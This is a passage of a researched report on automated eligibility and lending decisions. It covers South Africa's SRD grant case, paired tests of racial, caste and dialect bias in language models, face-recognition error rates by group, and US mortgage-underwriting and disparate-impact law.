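At the appeal hearing in August 2026, Jason Brickhill, counsel for the two organisations, said that database errors "may be as high as 33%", meaning that a third of applicants were wrongly excluded. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the argument in full, but its summary gives the figure as a "33% database error rate" without saying that this is an upper estimate.

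The closest figure to a wrongful rejection rate in the High Court judgment is an estimate that SASSA was rejecting 35 percent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. It comes from an October 2021 report by SALDRU, a labour and development research unit, and a team from the National Treasury. The report reasoned that the unemployment data were one to two years old and that South Africans move in and out of work often, so many people whom the databases showed as employed would have lost their jobs since. It did not count people who had been wrongly rejected.

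The 35 percent is thus a share of eligible claimants, whereas Brickhill's wording made his figure a share of all applicants. The estimate also dates from before April 2022. SASSA then used bank data mainly to reconsider rejected applications, so the estimate cannot measure errors in the present combination of checks. Still, Treasury staff helped produce the estimate, so the Treasury is poorly placed to dismiss it.

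The government estimates that 18.3 million people have incomes low enough to qualify, about 10 million more than receive the grant. That gap includes people who were never rejected by any check because they never applied, though campaigners sometimes treat all of it as wrongful exclusion. GroundUp's *Government must protect legitimate SRD grant applicants, say activists* reports one group's argument, based on similar figures, that wrongful exclusion is far more common than fraud. The group is quite likely right, even though such figures don't show how many people were wrongly rejected.

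Howson and colleagues at the Institute for Economic Justice come closer to measuring mistakes, because they compared SASSA's decisions with each person's own account of their means. Their survey, published after the High Court ruling, covered poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. About 76 percent met the criteria, and only 7.8 percent were both eligible and paid. Those figures imply that about 68 percent were wrongly excluded, but the team reports 71.7 percent.

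This share doesn't apply to applicants in general, because the survey sought out people who had gone without the grant. The survey is more useful for comparing the reasons for rejection. The bank check or another sign of income accounted for 71 percent of rejections, a failed identity check for 11 percent, and unemployment insurance records for 6 percent. Student aid records accounted for 4 percent, yet nobody surveyed reported receiving student aid. The sample was younger and better educated than actual applicants, so it probably understates the number of people who cannot manage the online form.

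| Figure | Share of whom or what | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 35% wrongly rejected | Eligible claimants | Estimate from outdated records, 2021 |
| 33% wrongly excluded | Applicants, in counsel's words | Upper estimate argued on appeal, 2026 |
| About 70% wrongly excluded | Poor adults who missed at least one of three payments | Survey of self-reported means |
| 99% refused | Appeals | Counsel's figure, 2026 |

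The parties agreed in the High Court that between 10 and 15 percent of approved applicants went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed early technical problems and people who had not updated their bank details or phone numbers.

### Why almost every appeal fails

Brickhill told the court that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99 percent fail. Twala's judgment gives no success rate, but the survey results are consistent with Brickhill's figure. Of the respondents who had applied, 84 percent had appealed at least once, and 5.3 percent had ever won. If each appeal has a 1 percent chance, someone who appeals five or six times has about a 5 or 6 percent chance of winning at least once.

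An appeal that runs the same check on the same deposits will nearly always produce the same answer, so a failure rate of 99 percent does not show whether the original rejections were right. Sibya could have appealed every month without ever being able to submit a receipt from the undertaker. The few appeals that succeeded probably did so because somebody had updated a database in the meantime.

The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow and needed to allow new evidence. Its counsel, Herman van Eeden, told the Supreme Court of Appeal that SASSA gives people its reasons for rejecting them, so they can correct the database and have the tribunal look again. This could work for someone whom the unemployment insurance fund still lists as employed, but it would not have worked for Sibya, because her bank record was accurate.

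### The state's case

The government's strongest argument concerns scale. About 15 million people are on the SRD system, and *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports Van Eeden's warning that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". SASSA cannot interview 15 million people every month, but staff would need to review only disputed cases. If each of a million monthly appeals took ten minutes, SASSA would need roughly 1,000 full-time staff, and fewer if better rules produced fewer appeals. Difficult cases would take longer, so the number could be several times higher.

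Better rules could still be automated. Software could ignore a single large deposit and count only money that arrives every month, which would have spared Sibya. But it could not easily identify money that a person regularly collects for a relative, so someone would have to examine those cases.

The Treasury argued that the government can spend only what it raises in taxes, since borrowing just delays the tax. It estimated that what the applicants wanted would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the threshold rise. That would add 37 to 56 percent to a social grants budget of about R250 billion. Brickhill replied that these were the largest possible figures and that his clients wanted gradual increases. The 2024 increase of R20 a month cost about R2 billion a year.

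A smaller figure is more relevant to the automated checks. The state said that if loans and gifts no longer counted as income, the cost could rise by up to R60 billion a year. At R370 a month, that would pay for 13.5 million more people, but the government estimates that only 10 million are eligible and not receiving the grant. Either the cost estimate is too high, or the state expected many people outside the 18.3 million to qualify. Elsewhere in his judgment, Twala describes the cost as rising *to* R60 billion, which would cover 13.5 million people in total and is much more plausible. He called the state's calculations highly speculative.

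The Treasury also defended the checks as protection against fraud and waste. Its counsel, Gilbert Marcus, said that any reasonable system of public benefits needs safeguards and that one handling millions of applications involves compromises. In the High Court, the Treasury had argued that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably as bank data. That is a fair point about people who hide wages paid into their accounts, but a bank check cannot detect cash earnings. It may approve somebody paid in cash and reject somebody who borrowed money for food.

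Little public evidence exists on how much fraud the checks prevent. allAfrica's *Most Social Grant Fraud Involves Officials, Not Beneficiaries, Report Says* describes a wider campaign in which SASSA reviewed about 292,000 grants and cancelled around 34,600, or 12 percent. Researchers cited in the article warn that a cancelled grant is not necessarily a fraudulent one. The recipient may have found a job, or failed the same kind of check that wrongly excluded others.

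The state also said it helps people who cannot apply by themselves through self-service kiosks at SASSA offices, call centres, email and outreach visits. Brickhill said that SASSA had only piloted the kiosks at some offices. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at an office. The department had earlier told the High Court that people could borrow a smartphone from friends, relatives or their chief.

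### The High Court judgment

Twala gave judgment on 23 January 2025. Regulations are rules that a minister makes under an Act of Parliament, and he found several of those governing the grant unconstitutional:

| Regulation | What it provided | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 3(2) | Online applications only | Add "or at the offices of the Agency" |
| 2(3)(c)(i) | Checks against databases | Invalid |
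| 2(3)(c)(ii) | Checks with banks | Invalid |
| 6(c) | No new evidence on appeal | Delete the word "not", so that people may submit it |
| 5(3)(a) | Payment only while the year's budget lasts | Invalid |
| 2(5) and 5(1) | Threshold of R624 and grant of R370 | Invalid; the minister must plan increases |

He also defined two terms that the regulations had left open. "Income" now means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means other regular money that benefits the recipient and to which they are legally entitled. The burial money would count as neither. He also ruled that SASSA's failure to pay approved applicants was unlawful. The state asked for about two years to fix the problems, but Twala gave it four months to produce its plans.

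The order leaves the new grant amount to the minister and strikes out the regulation that authorises the bank check. May writes, incorrectly, that the court ordered an increase to R624 and improvements to the check. Twala did not adopt the applicants' milder alternative, under which SASSA would have reported on how it could repair the check and disregarded the results until then. If his order takes effect unchanged, SASSA will be able to assess means only through a declaration and a questionnaire, so the state's fear of paying people who don't need the money has some basis.

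The applicants won only part of what they asked for. Twala refused to remove the questions about gifts and other money from the application form, holding that SASSA may ask them provided that it doesn't treat every answer as income.

Twala based the ruling mainly on section 27 of the Constitution, which gives people who cannot support themselves a right of access to social assistance. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise that right over time. Twala accepted that public money needs safeguards but found these unreasonable. Both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to keep the government's records up to date. He called the bank check "fully automated" and a blunt instrument, a phrase he attributed to SASSA's own reports.

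Twala also held that the government used the checks with an "ulterior purpose", to keep eligible people out and save money. The applicants said that the department had openly admitted this. The Treasury denied it and said that the online process existed to exclude people who did not qualify. One piece of evidence for the finding is that the government budgeted for far fewer people than it believed to be eligible. Twala put the budgeted number at 10.5 million. Paying that many people R350 a month would cost about R44 billion a year, which was the budget before the Treasury cut it. The applicants calculated that by 2024/25 the money would cover only 8 million people. A low budget is weaker evidence of intent than an internal document would be. The appeal judges could reject the finding about purpose and still agree that the checks are unreasonable.

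### The appeal

Twala granted leave to appeal in March 2025, which suspended his order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November, when the department told Parliament that it could not finalise its policy on permanent basic income support until the court gave judgment. In the meantime, the government has extended the SRD grant to March 2028.

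The checks have also spread while the order is suspended. The contracts that Open Secrets obtained provide for bank checks every six months on people receiving other grants, including those for children, older people and people with disabilities. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) accuses the Treasury of using conditions on SASSA's budget to force this expansion. The contracts also cover SRD checks and run until July 2027, so a ruling against the bank check could leave SASSA paying for a service it is no longer allowed to use, unless the contracts let it end them early.

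### Race and section 71

The case was about poverty and access to social assistance. Twala relied on the constitutional right to equality as well as section 27, but he compared people who apply for the SRD grant with people who apply for other grants, who can get help at an office. He made no finding about race, and the applicants did not bring the kind of claim that succeeded in the Western Cape policing case.

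Nobody appears to have measured whether the checks wrongly reject eligible people of one race more often than another. The rules contain no racial category, and a deposit of R1,000 disqualifies an applicant of any race. Any racial effect would come from differences in poverty and access. Howson and colleagues found that eligible people were more likely to be rejected if they were women, lived in rural areas, received a child support grant, held the older green identity book or applied on somebody else's phone. They do not list race as a risk factor, but some of these factors, especially rural location, probably differ by race because of where the homeland laws forced people to live.

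Most wrongful rejections could fall on one racial group even if the error rate were the same for every group. Suppose the checks wrongly reject 35 percent of eligible applicants in each group, and 90 percent of eligible applicants are black African. The risk ratio between groups is then 1, but 90 percent of the people wrongly rejected are black African. To find out whether the ratio is close to 1, researchers could ask a random sample of applicants for their population group and financial means, then compare the answers with SASSA's decisions.

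Twala's High Court judgment never mentions section 71, the data protection rule on solely automated decisions, even though he found that the bank check was fully automated and it determines whether people can buy food. Section 71 is also not among the nine grounds that the applicants' lawyers list. The applicants may have judged the constitutional route safer. They wanted to strike down rules that affected millions of people, whereas using section 71 would have meant arguing about profiling and exceptions, perhaps for no more than a chance to make representations.

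On appeal, the Global Center on AI Governance joined as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers legal argument. Its counsel, Lethogonolo Mokgoaroane, argued that an automated decision about support that people need to survive requires "individualised, intelligible reasons" and that a bare online rejection falls below the constitutional minimum. In describing the argument, Roberts mentions dignity, equality and just administrative action, but not section 71. If the court accepts the argument, SASSA would have to tell someone like Sibya which deposit had disqualified her, and the banks would have to send SASSA more than a total.

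## What controlled tests of AI models show

The SRD case did not examine whether an applicant's race changes a decision, and the medical schemes' records cannot show where their racial gap began. A paired test directly checks whether a marker, such as a name, an address, a dialect or a caste label, changes a system's decision. The tester submits two files that are identical except for that marker and compares the decisions. If they differ consistently, the marker caused the difference.

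The method comes from studies of human employers. Stanford Law School's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024) describes a 2003 experiment with résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and a later study that tested language models the same way. Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written prompts. Most recent tests use them because anyone can query them, whereas outsiders cannot query a bank's scoring model. The results therefore apply mainly to companies that use a language model to read applications, and less to conventional credit scoring, which usually does not take names as input.

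### How a paired test works

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model plays a bank's credit evaluator and scores an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The applicant always earns $50,000 a year, has a credit score of 680 and has missed no payments in five years. Only the description of the applicant changes, for instance from a young white man to a young Black man. As the title indicates, white men without degrees received the lowest ratings, which most people would not expect.

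Comparing a single pair of prompts proves little, because language models also react to trivial changes in wording. Testers need many pairs and a check on how often differences arise by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance across hiring, lending and medical triage. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none showed a significant effect of the applicant's name. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them mattered about as much as changing the name.

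Newer models show less racial bias in tests that use American names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of job applications. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap.

### Caste in India

The largest caste gap appeared in two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, Zaveri and Shah (2025) asked ChatGPT 1,000 times to pick three of 12 engineering résumés. Each time, they randomly attached four surnames from the Scheduled Castes (groups once treated as "untouchable"), four from the Scheduled Tribes (indigenous groups) and four from everyone else. An unbiased model would give the last group a third of the places, but GPT-3.5 gave it 84 percent and GPT-4 gave it 64 percent.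 GPT-3.5 shortlisted 63 percent of candidates from this group and 6 percent of those from the Scheduled Castes or Tribes. When the prompt included three résumés of people hired earlier, one from each group, the last group's share of places fell to 43 percent with GPT-3.5 and 37 percent with GPT-4.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found no such gap in four newer models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They took 210 résumés for 14 Indian jobs and made 80 versions of each with different names. Surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Individual scores could still differ sharply. For one surgeon's post, DeepSeek gave "Rahul Damor", whose surname is from a Scheduled Caste or Tribe, a score of 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" a score of 70. In other pairs, the Scheduled Caste or Tribe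 name scored higher. These differences may cancel out across a group, but they can still disadvantage individual applicants.

The two tests used different formats, so they do not establish that newer models have solved the problem. Zaveri and Shah made the model choose between candidates, while Roy and colleagues had it score each named résumé alone. A small preference can decide the choice between closely matched candidates without visibly changing a score. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the format would require running both formats on the same models.

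Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested advice instead of hiring decisions. Their 39,150 prompts, in English and in a mix of Hindi and English, came from imaginary technology workers who stated their caste, religion, home region or another characteristic and asked what salary, raise or fee to expect. For each pair of otherwise identical prompts, they calculated the gap between the two answers as a percentage of their average:

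Gap = |A − B| / ((A + B)/2) × 100

For caste, in English, the average gap ranged from 8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash to 38 percent with Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. A gap does not necessarily indicate bias, because the formula ignores which caste got the higher number. If a model answered 10 or 12 lakh rupees at random, whatever the user's caste, half of all pairs would differ by 18 percent, and the average gap would be 9 percent without any bias.

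Nair and colleagues therefore also measured whether a model ranked the castes in the same order from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. Sarvam scored 0.09, which is consistent with chance, so its 38 percent gap mostly reflects instability. Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller gap of 12 percent but one of the highest scores, 0.27, which is better evidence of a caste preference, though still a weak one. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) also found small differences. Models included a risk warning in 57.3 percent of answers to users from the general category and 53.4 percent of answers to users from the Other Backward Classes, a large official category of disadvantaged castes.

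All these tests either state the caste or signal it with a surname. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) used hints instead, such as a person wearing a janeu, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins. It asked 11 models questions about two people without giving enough information to answer, so the right reply was "unknown". In one example, a Llama model declined to answer about a man labelled Muslim or named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about "a person who prays five times a day". In models with downloadable weights, bias was more than six times higher with hints than with stated identities, and caste was the worst category. There were few caste hints, and only ten people in India checked them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a model that passes a test using names may show bias when a text mentions a school, club or village.

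### African American dialect

A person's way of writing can be such a hint. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* describes a study that gave several language models short sentences in African American English and standard English, and found the models biased against speakers of African American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extended the design to three housing scenarios and 260 sentences, each in four versions, two of them Nigerian. Because all four versions mean the same thing, any consistent difference in a model's answers comes from the dialect.

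*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning, first separately and then side by side, and found more bias in the side-by-side ratings. A company that asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than a test of single applications would predict.

Models also differ in how they handle African American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), Phi-4 chose a standard English continuation for a text in the dialect 60 percent of the time, while Gemma-3 chose a continuation in the dialect 63 percent of the time. The test did not involve decisions about people, but bias against speakers of the dialect is a risk in any system that reads people's writing, such as grant appeals or explanations of missed payments. No equivalent test seems to exist for the varieties of English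 that black South Africans speak.

### South African names, places and languages

No one appears to have published a paired test of whether a South African name, address or language changes a model's decision about a loan, a job or an insurance policy. The most closely related studies measure stereotypes.

For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete stories about people with 12 names, most of them South African. Characters with black African names tended to live in townships or on the urban edge, short of money and supported by family sacrifice. A character named Schalk, an Afrikaner name, had a bursary to study engineering at Stellenbosch and a plan for the year. The study used 112 prompts, 16 of them about economic development, so each combination of name, story and chatbot was tried essentially once. The two researchers interpreted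 the results themselves. A name may matter less when the model has detailed information about the person. When McKenna logged in to her own account, ChatGPT stopped placing her character in a New York apartment and made her a researcher in Makhanda, where McKenna works.

Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected stereotypes by telephone from 410 people in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. They then gave models two sentences, one mentioning a trait and the other a group, and checked whether the model inferred one from the other without good reason. These are the rates at which models endorsed the South African stereotypes:

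| Model | In English | In Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.1% | 17.8% |

Google's and OpenAI's newer models did worse than their older ones, perhaps because they have learned more about South African groups, including the stereotypes. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) found a similar pattern with places. It had language models adapted for decision-making rate locations on subjective topics such as intelligence and morality. All of them gave poorer regions lower ratings, and on intelligence, all but GPT-6 Luna were more biased than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The progress on American names has evidently not carried over to everything else, possibly because developers have worked hardest on the markers that testers use most.

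Safeguards can also depend on the language of the prompt. According to *Cross lingual bias in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 test prompts in English and none in Swahili. A South African test only in English could miss problems that Zulu or Sesotho speakers would face.

### Face recognition

Some applicants for the SRD grant must pass an automated face check. The software scores how alike two photographs are and treats them as the same person if the score reaches a cut-off. It can make two kinds of error. A false match accepts one person as another, which helps an impostor or, in a police search, implicates an innocent person. A false non-match rejects the right person, which would deny a genuine applicant the grant. Raising the cut-off reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

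Current tests find clear differences in false match rates between demographic groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one system's rates on real photographs, relative to the median group, were 2.5 for Indian faces, 1.0 for Black faces and 0.3 for white faces. Compared with white faces, the rate was about three times as high for Black faces and eight times as high for Indian faces. The rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men. In seven openly available systems, the highest group rate was about three times the lowest.

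There is less evidence on false non-matches. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested computer-generated faces at progressively lower image quality. In general, the system failed to recognise Black and Asian women more often than others, and the gap widened as quality fell. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test in which people stated their own race, found almost perfect recognition for every group in easy and medium photographs. In the hardest photographs, white people had the highest recognition rates, ahead of Black and mixed-race people. A photograph that an applicant takes with a cheap phone in poor light may be closer to the hardest ones.

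None of these tests covers SASSA's system, and SASSA does not appear to have published its error rates by race. Roughly 8 million people now receive the grant. If SASSA extends the check to all of them, and it fails to match even 1 percent of genuine recipients, it would wrongly reject about 80,000 people. SASSA could adapt the Brazilian test to use photographs that South Africans take on their own phones.

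### Passing the test and still producing a gap

A paired test of names changes only the name on a file and keeps everything else the same, including income, address and credit history. It therefore controls for every recorded factor through which race could affect the decision, and doesn't measure any disadvantage that apartheid left in those records.

Suppose a lender's model ignores names but approves 80 percent of applicants from suburbs and 50 percent of those from townships. The model would pass a test that changes only the name on each application. But if 70 percent of black African applicants and 2 percent of white applicants live in townships, and the rest live in suburbs, the lender approves 59 percent of the first group and 79 percent of the second. A test that changes the address would reveal the cause. If the model used the length of a person's credit history instead of their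 address, it could pass both tests and still approve the two groups at different rates.

The medical schemes' software may be a real example. Replacing a practitioner's surname might not have changed any of its flags, yet the schemes found black practitioners guilty more often.

Failing a paired test does not prove harm either. A model may score one name ten points lower, but the decision stays the same if both scores clear the cut-off. The company may also remove names before the model reads the file, or have staff review every refusal. Roy and colleagues therefore argue for testing the complete system, including its prompts, cut-offs and permissions, rather than the language model alone.

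### The test South Africa needs

A useful South African test would take real applications, remove identifying details, and run them through the system a lender or insurer actually uses. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) offers a template, because it built matched pairs from real American mortgage applications and compared the reasons for refusal as well as the decisions. It also criticises earlier lending tests for stating the applicant's race, when in practice race usually enters lending decisions through proxies.

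A South African test would need local markers, such as names, home addresses, schools and the language of any written text. Researchers could vary these one at a time and then together, since a Zulu name with a Soweto address may have a different effect from either alone. South Africans from several groups should check what each name suggests, because a name can signal class or age as well as race. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested anonymised résumés in Singapore that still mentioned languages, hobbies and volunteering, a design that would transfer easily to South Africa. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) built its test around neighbourhood names.

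The effect of an address is harder to interpret than the effect of a name. Lenders have no legitimate reason to use a name to predict repayment, so any consistent effect of names is hard to defend. But an address bears on the value of collateral, so a gap in results between Soweto and Sandton would show that location matters, but not that the lender's use of it is unfair. Comparing areas with similar house prices would narrow the possible explanations.

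The test also needs to measure noise by swapping one Zulu name for another, which shows how often the decision changes for reasons other than race. If decisions change in 10 percent of pairs, with 6 percent favouring the white applicant and 4 percent the black African one, a tester needs about 2,000 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is practical with software that responds in seconds.

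Finally, the researchers should run the unaltered files through the same system and compare approval rates by race. In the township example, the name test would show a gap of zero, while the unaltered files would show a gap of 20 percentage points. With both figures, the lender would know to look for the cause in the rest of the file.

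## What deployed systems in the United States, India and Namibia show

Anyone can run a paired test on a public AI model, but measuring what happens to real applicants requires records of their race and finances. American mortgage lenders have to collect both, so the United States is the best place to check whether software that isn't given applicants' race still passes on old discrimination. India and Namibia publish much less, though one Indian welfare system closely resembles the checks on South Africa's SRD grant.

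### The American redlining maps

The US government entered the mortgage market during the Great Depression. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) refinanced loans for people at risk of losing their homes, and the Federal Housing Administration insured lenders against losses on new loans. The HOLC also mapped 239 urban areas, grading each neighbourhood by credit risk and colouring the worst grade red. In the major cities, almost all African Americans and half of white residents lived in red areas. At those rates, the red areas of a city that was 10 percent Black would be about 18 percent Black. A red address was therefore a much weaker sign of race than an address in Soweto is today.

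The main evidence that the maps did lasting harm comes from Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*. They compared neighbourhoods on either side of the lines between grades, adjusting statistically for differences that predated the maps. The maps led to lower home ownership, lower house values and more segregation in later decades. The HOLC mapped only cities above a certain population, so as a check they also compared cities on either side of that cutoff and found broadly similar results.

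Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, argue that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) maps get too much of the blame for redlining. The Federal Housing Administration was already excluding the redlined neighbourhoods before the HOLC drew its maps, and its practices changed little afterwards. The HOLC itself lent widely in those neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners.

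The HOLC did not share its maps publicly, but The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023) reports that its parent agency held mapping workshops with several hundred institutions. Private lenders could have learned the method there without seeing the maps. *HOLC Maps* notes that researchers had used the boundaries without systematically examining how the HOLC drew them. If its staff traced existing divisions, some of the later gap would have appeared without the maps.

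Both studies may be right, since Fishback and colleagues measured where two federal programmes lent, and Aaronson and colleagues measured what later happened to the neighbourhoods. Neither measures the full effect of redlining. If the Federal Housing Administration refused to insure loans on both sides of a line, comparing the two sides misses that refusal. Which agency was responsible hardly matters for a lender's model today, because the model learns from house values and credit records that the exclusion helped to shape.

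### Mortgage software that cannot see race

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records of nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run all of these applications through underwriting software from a government-backed institution that buys mortgages, such as Fannie Mae. The software estimates the risk of default and recommends whether to approve the loan, but a human underwriter makes the final decision. Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants.

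The software is not allowed to use race, or proxies such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Fannie Mae's version uses the length of the applicant's credit history, missed payments, debts relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and savings. Yet if lenders had followed the software, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points, almost the same as in the lenders' own decisions. The average Black applicant had a credit score about 40 points lower than the average white applicant, a lower income, and a larger loan relative to the value of the house.

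Bhutta and colleagues then held more and more factors constant:

| Factors held constant | Black–white gap in refusals | Hispanic–white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, income, loan size, county, lender and others | 2 points | 1 point |

Lenders refused about 18 of every 100 Black applicants and about 8 of every 100 white applicants. Recorded differences in risk account for more than three-quarters of this gap, leaving about 2 refusals per 100 unexplained. A study of lending in the early 1990s by Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 8 refusals per 100. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall to better compliance with fair-lending law.

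Even the 2 points may not all be due to prejudice. Among applicants with identical recorded finances, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants. The software has no access to race, so the difference must come from something else it used that is missing from the data, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they refused white applicants with a given financial profile. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained racial gaps, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. That pattern would arise if strict lenders set high standards for savings and Black applicants had less saved. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a lender can be both strict and prejudiced.

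These results cover only unequal treatment of applicants with similar recorded characteristics. The study dropped applications without a valid credit score, which excludes many people with little credit history. It also treated each score as accurate, although Blattner and Nelson found that scores are less precise for under-served groups. It therefore counts a reliable borrower with an unfairly low score as a real risk. Most of the American gap runs through mediators, in the sense used earlier for South African lending, and Bhutta and colleagues say that past and present discrimination in other areas helped to create them.

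### Algorithms compared with loan officers

The claim that algorithms discriminate less than people owes much to *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a 2019 draft by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues. They studied interest rates on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and a similar institution, Freddie Mac, which carry the risk of default and charge lenders a set price for it. Two borrowers in the same risk category should therefore cost a lender the same. Lenders nevertheless charged Latino and Black borrowers 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more to buy a house and 3.6 more to refinance. On a $200,000 loan, 7.9 basis points add about $158 to the first year's interest. The draft also reported that lenders using algorithms discriminated about 40 percent less than those who met borrowers in person.

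The published version is less favourable to algorithms. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that financial technology lenders had racial gaps similar to other lenders' on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Their estimate of the annual cost to minority borrowers also fell, from $765 million to a little over $450 million. Using data from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences of only 1 to 2 basis points in interest rates, and no clear evidence that technology lenders had smaller gaps in refusals.

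Pricing software could produce a racial gap without any information about race, for example by charging more to people who seem unlikely to compare offers. But the human underwriters in the mortgage data do not look like a safeguard either. They were more likely to refuse minority applicants than similar white applicants when the software recommended approval, and more likely to approve white applicants when it recommended refusal. Some of this difference may reflect financial details missing from the data. It still raises doubts about laws such as section 71, which restrict decisions by software alone on the assumption that a person's involvement protects the applicant.

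### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Most of the American gap comes from neutral criteria such as credit scores, which a ban on intentional discrimination does not cover. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender must justify such criteria if they disadvantage a protected group, but the federal government has spent the past twenty months dismantling its own enforcement of that doctrine.

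Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* lists the first steps. In September 2025 the housing department, HUD, said it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, and in December the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions in its regulations. In January 2026 HUD proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact rule and leave the question to the courts. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

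The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made the most important change for lending when it rewrote the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed. The new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, ends disparate-impact liability, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

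Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, filed the first in May with three other plaintiffs, including BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lenders' models for discrimination. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October.

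The rule does not end every disparate-impact claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and that Act covers mortgages. The Act applies much less to car loans and to credit cards and other unsecured credit, so the new rule matters most there. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and says the justices may well find that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never allowed such claims. South Africa's ban on indirect discrimination is more secure because it is in the Constitution and the Equality Act, so a regulator cannot remove it by rewriting a rule.

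Some states are moving the other way. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, lists Illinois and New Jersey as states that have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill to increase enforcement. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

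New Jersey's rule, adopted in December 2025, also covers automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association's main complaints are that the rule lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids.

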